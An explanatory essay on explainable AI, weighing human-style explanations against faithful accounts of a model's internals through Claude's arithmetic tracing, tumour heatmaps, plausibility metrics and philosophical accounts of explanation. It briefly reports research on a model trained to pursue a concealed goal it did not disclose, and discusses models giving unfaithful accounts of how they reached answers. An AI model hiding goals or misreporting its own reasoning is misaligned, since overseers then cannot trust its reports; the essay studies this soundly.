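# Should explanations of AI models follow human reasoning or reproduce the model's internals?

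## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to tell people why an AI model produced a particular output. It is needed because developers do not write the rules a modern language model follows. The model learns procedures from training on large amounts of text, and its developers have to discover those procedures afterwards. Some researchers, in a field called interpretability, take trained models apart and trace the computation. Philosophers and psychologists have spent decades studying how people explain things to each other, which people mostly do by leaving nearly everything out. An explanation based on the traced computation can look quite unlike one a person would give, even for a two-digit sum.

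### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 when a user asks for the sum of 36 and 59. If the user then asks how it got the answer, it writes that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Children learn this method at school, and the arithmetic is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model computed the sum internally and found that it had used a different method.

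They found two parallel paths. One adds approximate values, so something near 36 plus something near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, so the answer has to end in 5. Together the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. No step corresponds to carrying the 1. In the school method, the carry takes information from the ones column to the tens column, but the approximate path doesn't obviously need that because it works on both whole numbers from the start.

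A model's internals are its weights, its activations and the steps that lead from one activation to the next. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers the model computes as a particular input passes through its layers. At any one stage they form a long list, which the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, suggest picturing as the position of a point in space. Some directions in that space stand for things a person would recognise. Researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they moved the point further along it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

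Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them serve several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's computation using 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later ones, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Because the diagram describes the imitation, they tested it on the original model by changing some activations and checking whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

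The most persuasive of these checks used a citation. The feature for "6 plus 9" also became active when the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in a feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. They also traced the longer conversation, in which the user asks for an explanation, and found the same features behind the 95, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

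Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the mismatch to the model learning separately to do sums and to explain them. The model may learn to explain sums by simulating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do them "in its head" without such a guide.

This is good evidence for the two paths, since changing a feature and getting 1998 shows that a path matters. It is weaker evidence that nothing in the model carries a 1, because a carry could be in a part of the computation that the tool doesn't capture. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, the imitation misses part of the computation, and the published diagrams simplify it further.

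A newer experiment on a different model suggests that this gap is worth worrying about. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained simple classifiers that could read the carry from the activations of Olmo-3, an open model, during addition. Dalton then tried to flip the carry between 0 and 1 to see whether the answer changed accordingly. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs on the finished model and in 1.6% on an earlier training stage; another method never did. So a model's activations can contain information about the carry even when no one can show that the model uses it. Dalton calls the 2025 Anthropic evidence suggestive but not definitive.

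Other work supports the general picture of parallel partial results. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds with 28 neurons in a single layer. The neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum's position in a cycle of a different length (2, 5, 10 and so on), so one cluster alone can't determine the answer. The model reuses these neurons for questions like "what month is six months after August?", where it first adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from month questions into plain sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches.

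### Which account is better, and for whom

The carrying account is much better than the account with two paths for teaching a child to add. Carrying is correct, the child can check each line, and it works for numbers of any length.

The carrying account is worse for an engineer who has to decide whether to let the model add up invoices, because it suggests a procedure that works as well on nine digits as on two. The tracing found a rough estimate combined with a memorised table for single digits. That combination may or may not work on nine digits, so the engineer would know to test it. The tracing also suggests what the mistakes might look like, such as a wrong total with the right last digit.

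With a person, one explanation would usually meet both needs. Someone who explains carrying well can usually carry, and usually did so to get the answer. Queloz and Beckmann use the same sum to argue that it is unsafe to infer a language model's method from its explanation. Claude describes a sound method and gets the right answer, but separate mechanisms may produce the description and the answer. If so, a good explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

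### Faithfulness, plausibility and heatmaps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Claude's explanation about carrying is highly plausible but, as far as the tracing shows, unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than one the judge finds unconvincing.

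Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. Evidence that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model relied on.

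Highlighting of this kind is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. On images, the scores appear as a heatmap. A feature here is a piece of the input, such as a word or a pixel, whereas the features in the wiring diagram above are units inside a network. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of testable claims. If the explanation marks certain words as the important ones, erasing them should change the model's decision, and erasing the rest should not.

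A feature attribution can pass such a test even if the recipient, the person who gets the explanation, learns very little from it. All four digits of 36 and 59 matter to both the school method and the two paths, so a heatmap that highlighted every digit would be true of both. A feature attribution also scores each part as though it contributed independently, but the 6 determines the last digit of the sum only together with the 9.

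Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### What people expect from an explanation

The best-known case for starting from how people explain things is Miller's (2018) survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, though the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He reviewed more than 250 social science publications on how people define, choose and present explanations, mostly everyday explanations of why a particular event happened, and drew four findings from them.

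People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened rather than something else they had expected, even if they never mention the alternative. Miller gives the example of a program that labels pictures of arthropods. An answer to "Why is this a spider rather than a beetle?" only needs to mention that it has eight legs and beetles have six, and can leave out the wings and eyes.

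Explanations are also selective. People hardly ever want the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a very large number, with biases that psychologists have studied. These causes matter more in an explanation than probabilities do. Miller grants that truth and likelihood matter, but people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a cause explains it. Explaining is also social, in that the explainer passes knowledge to a listener and fits it to what they think the listener already believes.

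An explanation of the sum can be contrastive and selective without falsely saying that Claude carried the 1. If a pupil forgets to carry, gets 85, and asks why the answer is 95 *rather than 85*, "Because you have to carry the 1" is about as good a reply as anyone could give. If the question is why *Claude* wrote 95 rather than 85, the traced paths support an equally short answer: its rough estimate was near 92, and 85 is too far off. It wrote 95 rather than 96 because the other path had fixed the last digit at 5.

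Miller's evidence comes from people explaining things to each other. He extends it to machines by arguing that because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect human-like explanations from them. He also writes that if an explanation is meant to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing one might sometimes serve better than the true cause. Comparing this with Jacovi and Goldberg's case of the judge shows the dispute clearly.

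### Three answers

One answer is that explanations should reproduce the model's internals. People want explanations mainly to decide whether to rely on a model's next output, and Queloz and Beckmann argue that a track record is not enough to decide this. Their example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model may have scored well on a medical benchmark by using shortcuts that fail on this patient. The doctor cannot look up how it did on similar cases, because she is still trying to work out which cases are similar. The model's internal mechanisms are what carries over from past cases to this one, so an explanation has to describe them.

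On this view, asking the model for an explanation is no substitute. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) contrasts explanations grounded in a model's mechanism with the ungrounded text a model produces on request. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists calculation among the things models can fail to describe accurately. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether open models' reports carry information about deliberate changes to their computation, and the result was negative. A model may also conceal information. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a concealed goal, and although the model tended not to disclose the goal in conversation, researchers found features for it in the model's internals.

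Others would keep the content of an explanation faithful to the model's internals but put it in a form that suits human reasoning. Miller argues that extracting and displaying a causal chain is only causal attribution, and that most lay users could not understand the chain, however well it was drawn. Someone still has to choose the causes that bear on the recipient's question. Interpretability researchers already do this. Lindsey and colleagues describe what they present as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". If every usable account of the internals is a selection, the argument goes, it may as well be made with the recipient in mind, provided that everything it includes is true of the model.

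This assumes that what an explanation says can be separated from how it says it, which has to be argued for separately. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it, arguing that a single sequential story can capture at most one of many pathways running at once. But a couple of ordinary sentences can describe at least two pathways.

The remaining answer is that an explanation should justify the model's decision, without claiming to describe its internals. A justification, in Miller's sense, shows why a decision is good without necessarily showing how anyone reached it. Human explanations are a precedent for this. Cappelen and Dever point out in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that people have always explained and justified what they do while knowing nothing about the networks in their own brains. We can check an accountant's total, for example, by going through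 the working, and if the working is correct, the total is right regardless of what went on in the accountant's head.

Claude's reply about carrying the 1 would count as a justification if it were worded differently. "6 and 9 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1" proves that 95 is correct, no matter what produced that answer. But Claude's wording, "I added the ones", is a claim about how it got the answer.

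## Explanation content and explanation form

To make explanations that are true of a model's internals and also easy to follow, researchers need to be able to change an explanation's form without changing its content. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, argue that this is possible, and that researchers often try to fix the content when the problem is in the form. They use "form" to mean the way an explanation represents features and the decision process, and argue that it should suit how people reason. The content can be unlike anything a person would have come up with. They compare the machine to an alien that should speak a human language, with subjects and predicates, but shouldn't be made to repeat the exact words a human would have used.

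Two months after the first version, the same three researchers substantially revised the paper and reissued it as *The XAI alignment problem* (XAI means explainable AI). They called it a position paper without theories, experiments or results, and added three principles. First, the form of an explanation should support the way people reason about the task. Second, an explanation should satisfy two assumptions that people make when they explain things to each other, namely that it truthfully reflects how the decision was made and that a more plausible explanation indicates a better decision. Third, an explanation should serve the recipient's purpose, such as catching the model's mistakes.

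In a 2025 revision, Jin and colleagues add two theorems, a simulation and new analyses of data from their earlier work on brain scans. They criticise plausibility more harshly, calling it an "unscientific" and "unethical" criterion for judging explanations, but they also concede a point. In 2023 they argued that making explanations more plausible could not make a model more understandable. In the revision they accept that plausible features are enough to make an explanation understandable, and deny only that such features are necessary.

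### A heatmap of a brain tumour

Their main example in 2023 is a network that looks at a magnetic resonance image (MRI) of a patient's brain and predicts whether a tumour is low grade or high grade. A heatmap shows the doctor which regions mattered most. So the doctor sees a highlighted region and a predicted grade, and has to supply two steps in between:

highlighted region → [the region shows enhancement] → [enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour] → predicted grade

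Enhancement is the brightening of tissue on a scan after an injection of contrast dye. The doctor has to recognise it in the highlighted region and know what it implies about the grade. An experienced doctor does both without noticing.

Now suppose the heatmap highlights tissue outside the tumour. The doctor doesn't know what the network found there, and knows no rule that connects that tissue with the grade, so both brackets stay empty. The network may have picked up a quirk of the scanner, or a real correlation that medicine hasn't described yet. The heatmap would look the same either way, so the doctor can't tell which it is.

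This largely fits how neurosurgeons reacted to such heatmaps in an earlier study by the group. They preferred heatmaps that missed part of what they thought important to ones that included extra regions, which they found confusing. Even when a heatmap was plausible, some asked why the network had highlighted those regions and not other, equally plausible ones.

Jin and colleagues conclude that a heatmap needs a description of the highlighted feature as well as its location. For the ordinary tumour, a caption that names the enhancement supplies this description. For the strange tissue, a caption might mention an unusual texture. The doctor still wouldn't know why that texture should go with a high grade, but could look for it in other patients.

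The 2025 revision has an easier case, a photograph of a bee that a model wrongly labels as a fly. The heatmap highlights the insect's body and eyes, where a person would look, so it seems reasonable and gives the reader nothing to object to. With a text description added, the explanation is that the insect has a green body and big eyes. Someone who knows insects can then object that some bees are green too, and that this one's eyes don't cover its whole face as a fly's would.

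Jin and colleagues split such an explanation into three claims: that the photograph contains the feature, that the feature was important for the prediction, and that the feature distinguishes flies from bees. A heatmap conveys only the second claim and leaves the recipient to work out the other two.

### Measuring plausibility as overlap

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, but this is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to have a program compare the pixels that the heatmap highlights with those a person would consider important, such as the outline of a tumour. Someone, or sometimes another AI model, marks the important pixels beforehand. For text, the program compares words instead.

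A common score is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the doctor marks 100 pixels, the heatmap highlights 100, and they share 50. Then 150 pixels are in at least one mask, so the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Identical masks score 1. Another score is the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the doctor's mask, which here is 50/100, or 0.5.

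A single score like this can be the same for heatmaps that differ in ways that matter to doctors. Suppose a doctor marks 100 pixels. A heatmap that highlights 50 of them and nothing else has an intersection over union of 50/100. A heatmap that highlights all 100 plus 100 others has 100/200. Both score 0.5, but the neurosurgeons clearly preferred heatmaps that leave out marked pixels to heatmaps that add unmarked ones.

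A more basic problem is that the calculation doesn't involve the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns that such metrics compare explanations with human knowledge that is independent of the model. A program that ignored the network and traced the tumour would get a perfect score. Tracing tumours is a useful task, and researchers who work on it use the same scores, but Jin and colleagues point out that nobody asks for an explanation merely to find out where something is.

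Still, plausibility is a common measure. Jin and colleagues count 62 papers that used it out of 181 with a quantitative evaluation, or 34.3%. The 181 come from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) that warns against confusing plausibility with correctness. Many researchers had used an even weaker method, showing a few reasonable-looking examples that they may have cherry-picked. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), another review of evaluation methods, still lists plausibility as something an explanation should have, on the grounds that it makes people more willing to accept explanations and better able to interpret them.

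### Misleading explanations

Jin and colleagues worry about this greater acceptance. When a person gives a plausible explanation for a decision, the decision is usually sound, so it makes sense to listen to someone's reasons before following their advice. But if developers tune a model's explanations to look human, the explanations will look human even when the model is wrong. Users will then either notice this and stop trusting the model, or miss it and accept the model's mistakes.

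Tuning explanations for plausibility also has a drawback whether or not the explanation method is faithful. If the method doesn't have to be faithful, its explanations can end up having nothing to do with how the model makes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations people wrote. If the method must stay faithful, the only way to get more human explanations is to change the model so that it decides more like a human, which may make it less accurate.

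In the 2025 revision, Jin and colleagues return to the study with neurosurgeons to check that plausibility affects what people do. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 scans. For each scan, they made an initial judgement, saw the network's prediction with a heatmap, and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions that agreed with the network and 3.82 in the 95 that disagreed. After adjusting for the difficulty of each scan, the researchers estimate that a rating above 5 raised the chance of agreement from 77% to 94%.

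I would not put much weight on the causal claim. There were only two grades to choose from, so a doctor could agree with the network without having been influenced by it, as the paper acknowledges. A doctor who had already decided that the tumour was high grade might also rate a heatmap more highly because it came with the same conclusion. The study recorded the doctors' initial judgements, so a better test would be whether those who initially disagreed with the network switched more often when the heatmap was plausible.

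The other analysis, by Jin and colleagues, compares 16 methods of making heatmaps. They applied the methods to five networks that graded about 89% of tumours correctly and differed only in their random starting weights. They measured plausibility as the share of important features inside the tumour's outline, and counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the probability the network gave to the correct grade by more than 0.75. Across 370 test cases for each method, the methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

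That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because an explanation must have a plausibility above 0.75 to count as misleading. A method with higher plausibility overall will therefore tend to produce more misleading explanations, and also more plausible explanations of correct predictions. The correlation doesn't show whether plausibility drops when the network is wrong, which is what a doctor needs to know. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness. Five with similar and relatively high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five is too few for a statistical test.

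### When a doctor and a model do better together

The theorems are about precisely this drop. Let *h* be the accuracy of the doctor alone and *m* the accuracy of the model alone. The doctor looks at each prediction and its explanation and either accepts the prediction or rejects it and decides alone. Let *a* be the share of the model's correct predictions that the doctor accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong predictions that the doctor accepts. The accuracy of the two together is then

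*t* = *h* + *m*(1 − *h*)*a* − *h*(1 − *m*)*w*

The first term is the doctor's own accuracy. The middle term is the gain from accepting a correct prediction when the doctor would have been wrong, and the last term is the loss from accepting a wrong prediction when the doctor would have been right.

If plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is correct, the doctor accepts right and wrong predictions equally often, and *a* equals *w*. The formula then reduces to a weighted average of *h* and *m*, and an average can't be higher than both. For the pair to beat both members, *a* has to be sufficiently larger than *w*. When the doctor is at least as accurate as the model, the condition is

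*a* > *w* × *h*(1 − *m*) / *m*(1 − *h*)

and when the model is more accurate, the right-hand side increases by (*m* − *h*) / *m*(1 − *h*).

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time. If the doctor accepts 90% of the model's predictions, whether right or wrong, the pair is right 89% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. If the doctor accepts 90% of the correct predictions but only 40% of the wrong ones, the pair is right 93% of the time. A model that is less accurate than the doctor can also help if its explanations make its mistakes easy enough to spot.

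Jin and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop trying to maximise plausibility and instead judge explanation methods by how well plausibility tracks correctness. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it gives designers a target they can measure. The experiments on overreliance bear on whether real explanations meet that target.

But the proofs assume a simple doctor, who decides as if the model had said nothing after rejecting its prediction, and who is equally accurate on every scan. Real doctors know that some cases are harder for them than others. Suppose a doctor is confident about 70 patients out of 100 and gets 67 of them right, but is unsure about the other 30 and gets 15 right. The doctor's accuracy is 82%. A model that is right 90% of the time in both groups would get 27 of those 30 right. If the doctor follows the model whenever unsure, the pair gets 94 right and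 beats both, without any explanation. The paper also claims to prove that a model giving only its answer can never produce such a team, but that proof relies on the same assumption. People can use knowledge of their own weak spots, as well as explanations, to work out when to accept a prediction.

### Where form limits content

The tumour example suggests that one can improve the form of an explanation without changing its content, and for some pairs of forms this is true. Suppose a network predicts a high grade only when a scan shows both enhancement and swelling. A sentence, an if-then rule, or a table with a row for each of the four combinations of the two signs can express this. All three have the same content, so a designer can choose whichever one doctors find easiest.

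A heatmap is a format rather than a fourth option, but choosing one also limits the content of an explanation, even unintentionally, because a heatmap can't show how features interact. A second network, for example, could predict a high grade when *either* sign is present. On a scan with both signs, a heatmap that divides the prediction between regions would give the two regions equal weight for both networks. But the networks would disagree about the next patient, who has swelling and no enhancement, and the doctor couldn't predict this from the heatmaps. A heatmap also couldn't show how the 6 and the 9 combined in Claude's sum.

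One remedy, proposed in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025), is to pair an explanation with a second one that supplies the details users would probably get wrong from the first. Here, adding the note "both signs are needed" to the heatmap would be enough. Deciding which pairs of features need a note gets harder as the number of features grows, since a heatmap with 20 regions has 190 pairs.

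Richer forms of explanation can be wrong in more ways. A highlight over the bright part of a tumour is faithful if that region mattered to the prediction. A caption that reads "enhancement" also implies that the network responded to the region's brightness, when it might have responded to its shape or position. The caption therefore needs its own test, even when the highlight is faithful.

The second bracket, "Enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour", is worse because it is medical knowledge that stays true whatever the network does. Readers will probably take it for the network's reason when it appears in the explanation. Jin and colleagues want the machine to fill in these steps so that doctors have less room to read their own expectations into a heatmap. That is an improvement only if the steps come from the network. If a designer copies them from a textbook, the explanation will be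 correct about the subject but possibly false about the model, like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

So their claim that content can vary freely once the form is right holds only among forms expressive enough for that content. An explanation in sentences makes claims about the model that a heatmap does not, and someone has to check whether those claims are true.

### Plausibility as a check on the model

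*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) takes a more favorable view of plausibility, arguing that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible. The insect photographs seem to contain a counterexample. In one of them, the model correctly labels a bee, and the explanation is that there is a flower in the picture. Most people would understand this at once and see that it is a bad reason for calling something a bee. The explanation is intelligible but implausible, and its implausibility is useful because it alerts people that the model may well fail on a bee that is sitting on a wall.

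This kind of check on what the model has learned is the best use of plausibility, but it works only if the explanation is faithful. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, repeats an older point by Gilpin and colleagues that an unreasonable explanation can mean either that the model processes information badly or that the explanation method is faulty. A researcher can't tell which from the heatmap alone and first has to test the method, for instance by removing the flower from the picture and checking whether the prediction changes.

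Jin and colleagues accept this use. They cite Adebayo and colleagues' measure of whether low plausibility signals that a model has picked up a spurious correlation. They also don't object to training a model to rely on the features a person would use, as long as nobody mistakes this for a better way of explaining. If a model switches from relying on flowers to relying on antennae, faithful heatmaps will become more plausible because the model has changed, not the explanation method.

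But such a check can only compare the model with what people already know. The network that relied on tissue outside the tumour would fail whether it had learned a quirk of the scanner or a real sign of a high-grade tumour. To find out which, the doctors would need to test whether that tissue still predicts the grade in scans from other machines and hospitals.

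## Whether an explanation must describe the mechanism

When a network grades a tumour from a brain scan, a caption explaining the grade can describe the tumour correctly but misstate how the network reached the grade. To be true of the network, the caption might have to describe the mechanism, meaning the steps that led from the scan to the grade. But people often explain their own decisions without knowing what their neurons did, and some philosophers think AI models can be explained in the same way.

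### The argument from human self-explanation

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* opens with an imaginary woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank shows her everything: 10 layers of 128 neurons, about 150,000 weighted connections, the 100,000 numbers that describe her, and the calculation that turns them into 550. None of it helps, because Lucie wanted to know whether the problem was her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for identifying fake reviews, describes explanations like the bank's as "model-faithful rationales that no one can use".

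Cappelen and Dever conclude at the end of the book that nobody needs to know the internal computation to explain a decision, because people can explain themselves without knowing what happens in their brains. They also find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant. If it is, researchers who study a network's internals to explain its decisions are looking in the wrong place.

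That last step doesn't follow. We can usually explain why a man shouted at his neighbour without neurology, but if a scan shows a tumour pressing on his frontal lobe, the tumour may well belong in the explanation.

The earlier step needs the extra premise that AI models resemble people in whatever makes human explanations work. When a woman says she left a party because she was tired, she mentions one cause and her listener supplies the rest. He gets tired himself, so he can guess that she would have stayed if she had taken a nap, but not if the music had been better. He has no similar experience of being SmartCredit to draw on. Cappelen and Dever themselves point out that AI systems differ from people in construction, abilities and history.

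They also discuss a network that detects stop signs. Its training gives us reason to think it responds to some property that most of the stop signs in the training photographs had and most of the other photographs lacked. That property may be something other than being a stop sign, and a few bits of coloured tape can make an image classifier go wrong. If a driver says "I stopped because there was a stop sign", we can be fairly sure that tape on the sign wouldn't have mattered, but we can't conclude that from the same explanation of the network's behaviour.

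Human explanations are also less successful than the argument assumes. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, no one mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought people in this situation come up with a plausible theory of what usually causes such a choice. Claude's account of carrying the 1 looks like the same kind of mistake.

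The experimenters, though, found the effect of position by comparing choices, without examining anyone's brain. "Because it was on the right" is a causal explanation that mentions no neurons. So an explanation can get the cause right without describing the brain, but asking the shoppers was a bad way to find the cause.

### Levels of description

The position of the stockings and the firing of neurons belong to different levels of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in 1982, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that looks for the causal steps inside a model.

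Marr's computational level concerns what a system computes and why. In the case of Claude's sum, it adds two numbers. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents the numbers and what procedure it follows, such as carrying the 1 or combining a rough estimate with a last digit. The implementation level concerns how the procedure is physically carried out, which for a language model means multiplying large tables of numbers on computer chips. Researchers already know nearly everything about the implementation level, and it is more or less what the bank showed Lucie.

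Hardly anyone who asks for the mechanism wants a list of every multiplication the model performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the algorithm, and their standard is strict. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For two-digit sums that Claude gets right, the addition method taught in school is behaviourally faithful, but the tracing suggests that it isn't explanatorily faithful.

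### Explaining by what would change

*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies a different standard to AI, taken from the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. It consists of a generalisation that connects some variable *X* with the outcome *Y*, plus the value that *X* actually had. The generalisation must be at least roughly true and give the actual outcome for the actual value of *X*. It must also give the correct outcome for at least one change to *X* that would have produced a different outcome. The change must be an intervention, meaning that it affects *Y* only through *X*.

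For a model *b* and a generalisation *G*, this means *G*(*x*₁) must be within a chosen margin of *b*(*x*₁), where *x*₁ is the actual input. There must also be another input, *x*₂, for which the model gives a different output and *G*(*x*₂) is still within that margin of *b*(*x*₂).

Buijsman argues that a single counterfactual is not enough for an explanation. "The window wouldn't have broken if the baseball had been slower" sounds like an explanation because everyone can guess the underlying rule that glass breaks when the ball exceeds a certain speed. "The window wouldn't have broken if the Earth had been heavier" could also be true, but it is baffling until someone explains that the ball would have hit the ground first. Similarly, one existing method for explaining loan decisions can produce a rule that refuses a clerk under 26 with no car and an income of 800, and add that an income above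 900 would have been accepted. An otherwise identical applicant with an income of 850 still can't tell whether they would get the loan. By this standard, a heatmap isn't a full explanation either, though Buijsman thinks heatmaps are useful for catching models that rely on the wrong part of an image.

Woodward's conditions do not require an explanation to list intermediate steps. One of Buijsman's examples is a classifier that labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled the dragonfly correctly when the shovel was red or blue. A plausible explanation is that the classifier answers "banana" when a picture is mostly yellow.

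A much simpler classifier might look at nine coloured squares and answer "banana" if more than half are yellow. One program could do this by counting the yellow squares and checking whether there are at least five. Another could do it without counting, by repeatedly crossing off one yellow square together with one square of any other colour until no such pair is left, then answering "banana" if any yellow squares remain. The explanation "It answered 'banana' because most of the squares were yellow" is true of both programs. If five squares are yellow, turning one of them blue changes both programs' answers, and turning a blue square red changes neither.

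The abstract account is also better than a more detailed one that lists the five yellow squares, which would wrongly suggest that those five were special. Woodward makes this point with a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. But an explanation can be too abstract. Suppose the pigeon also pecks in response to food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain, and "stimulating" covers all of these as well as red things. "Because the card was stimulating" would then apply to more pecks, but it is a worse explanation of this one, since food, tickling and electrical signals had nothing to do with it.

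Buijsman therefore prefers explanations that are as abstract as possible without bringing in irrelevant factors. An explanation is also better if it covers more cases, even across different models. One classifier learned to recognise the tench, a fish, by looking for fingers, because anglers often hold it up in photographs. A hiring system might reject women for engineering jobs for a similar reason, because an irrelevant feature correlated strongly with the right answer in its training data. An explanation that covers both cases is deeper than a complete list of one model's inputs and outputs, which would reproduce the model perfectly but explain very little.

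However, an abstract account can fail without warning. Suppose the counting program stores its total in a way that returns to 0 after 255. Given a picture with 1,000 squares, 600 of them yellow, it would count 88 and classify the picture as not a banana. The program that crosses off pairs would still classify it correctly. The explanation "most of the squares were yellow" does not reveal this difference. Finding where such an account fails requires testing unusual inputs or looking inside the model.

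### Explanations that imitate the model

Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that these explanations "must be wrong". If the simple model agreed with the original on every input, we wouldn't need the original, so the two must differ on some inputs. If they agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, so Rudin concludes that we can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

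An imitation that agrees almost perfectly with a model may still misdescribe how the model computes its predictions. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. But both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could learn the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" and still match the model fairly well. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial model used in US bail and parole decisions, of depending on race.

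That rule also fails as an explanation under Woodward's account. If we change a defendant's race and keep age and criminal history the same, a model that doesn't use race gives the same prediction. The rule matches the model's outputs but wrongly implies that changing race would change the prediction.

The more general argument, that every explanation must be wrong, is weaker because it relies on the assumption that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. "This loan would have been approved if the income had been 950 and everything else the same" can be entirely true, even though it omits what anyone would need to decide other applications. Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much, and gives the example of an image classifier whose heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". That is a good reason to give more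 information than a heatmap can, but it doesn't show that a short explanation has to be false.

Some risk of error also may not rule out trust. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that human scientists always risk being wrong when they generalise from evidence, and argues that explanations can still provide public reasons for accepting an opaque model's output. But this works better when people know roughly how large the risk is and where errors are likely.

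### Idealisation

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that the imitations can explain the model even though they misrepresent it. Scientists often use helpful falsehoods, called idealisations. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but a student who learns the law still understands gases better. To explain why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed, biologists use a model in which the bats meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population.

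Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a widely used method of feature attribution. To explain why a network labelled a photograph as a cat, LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different patches greyed out and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more if they are more similar to the original, and shows the user the patches with the largest weights.

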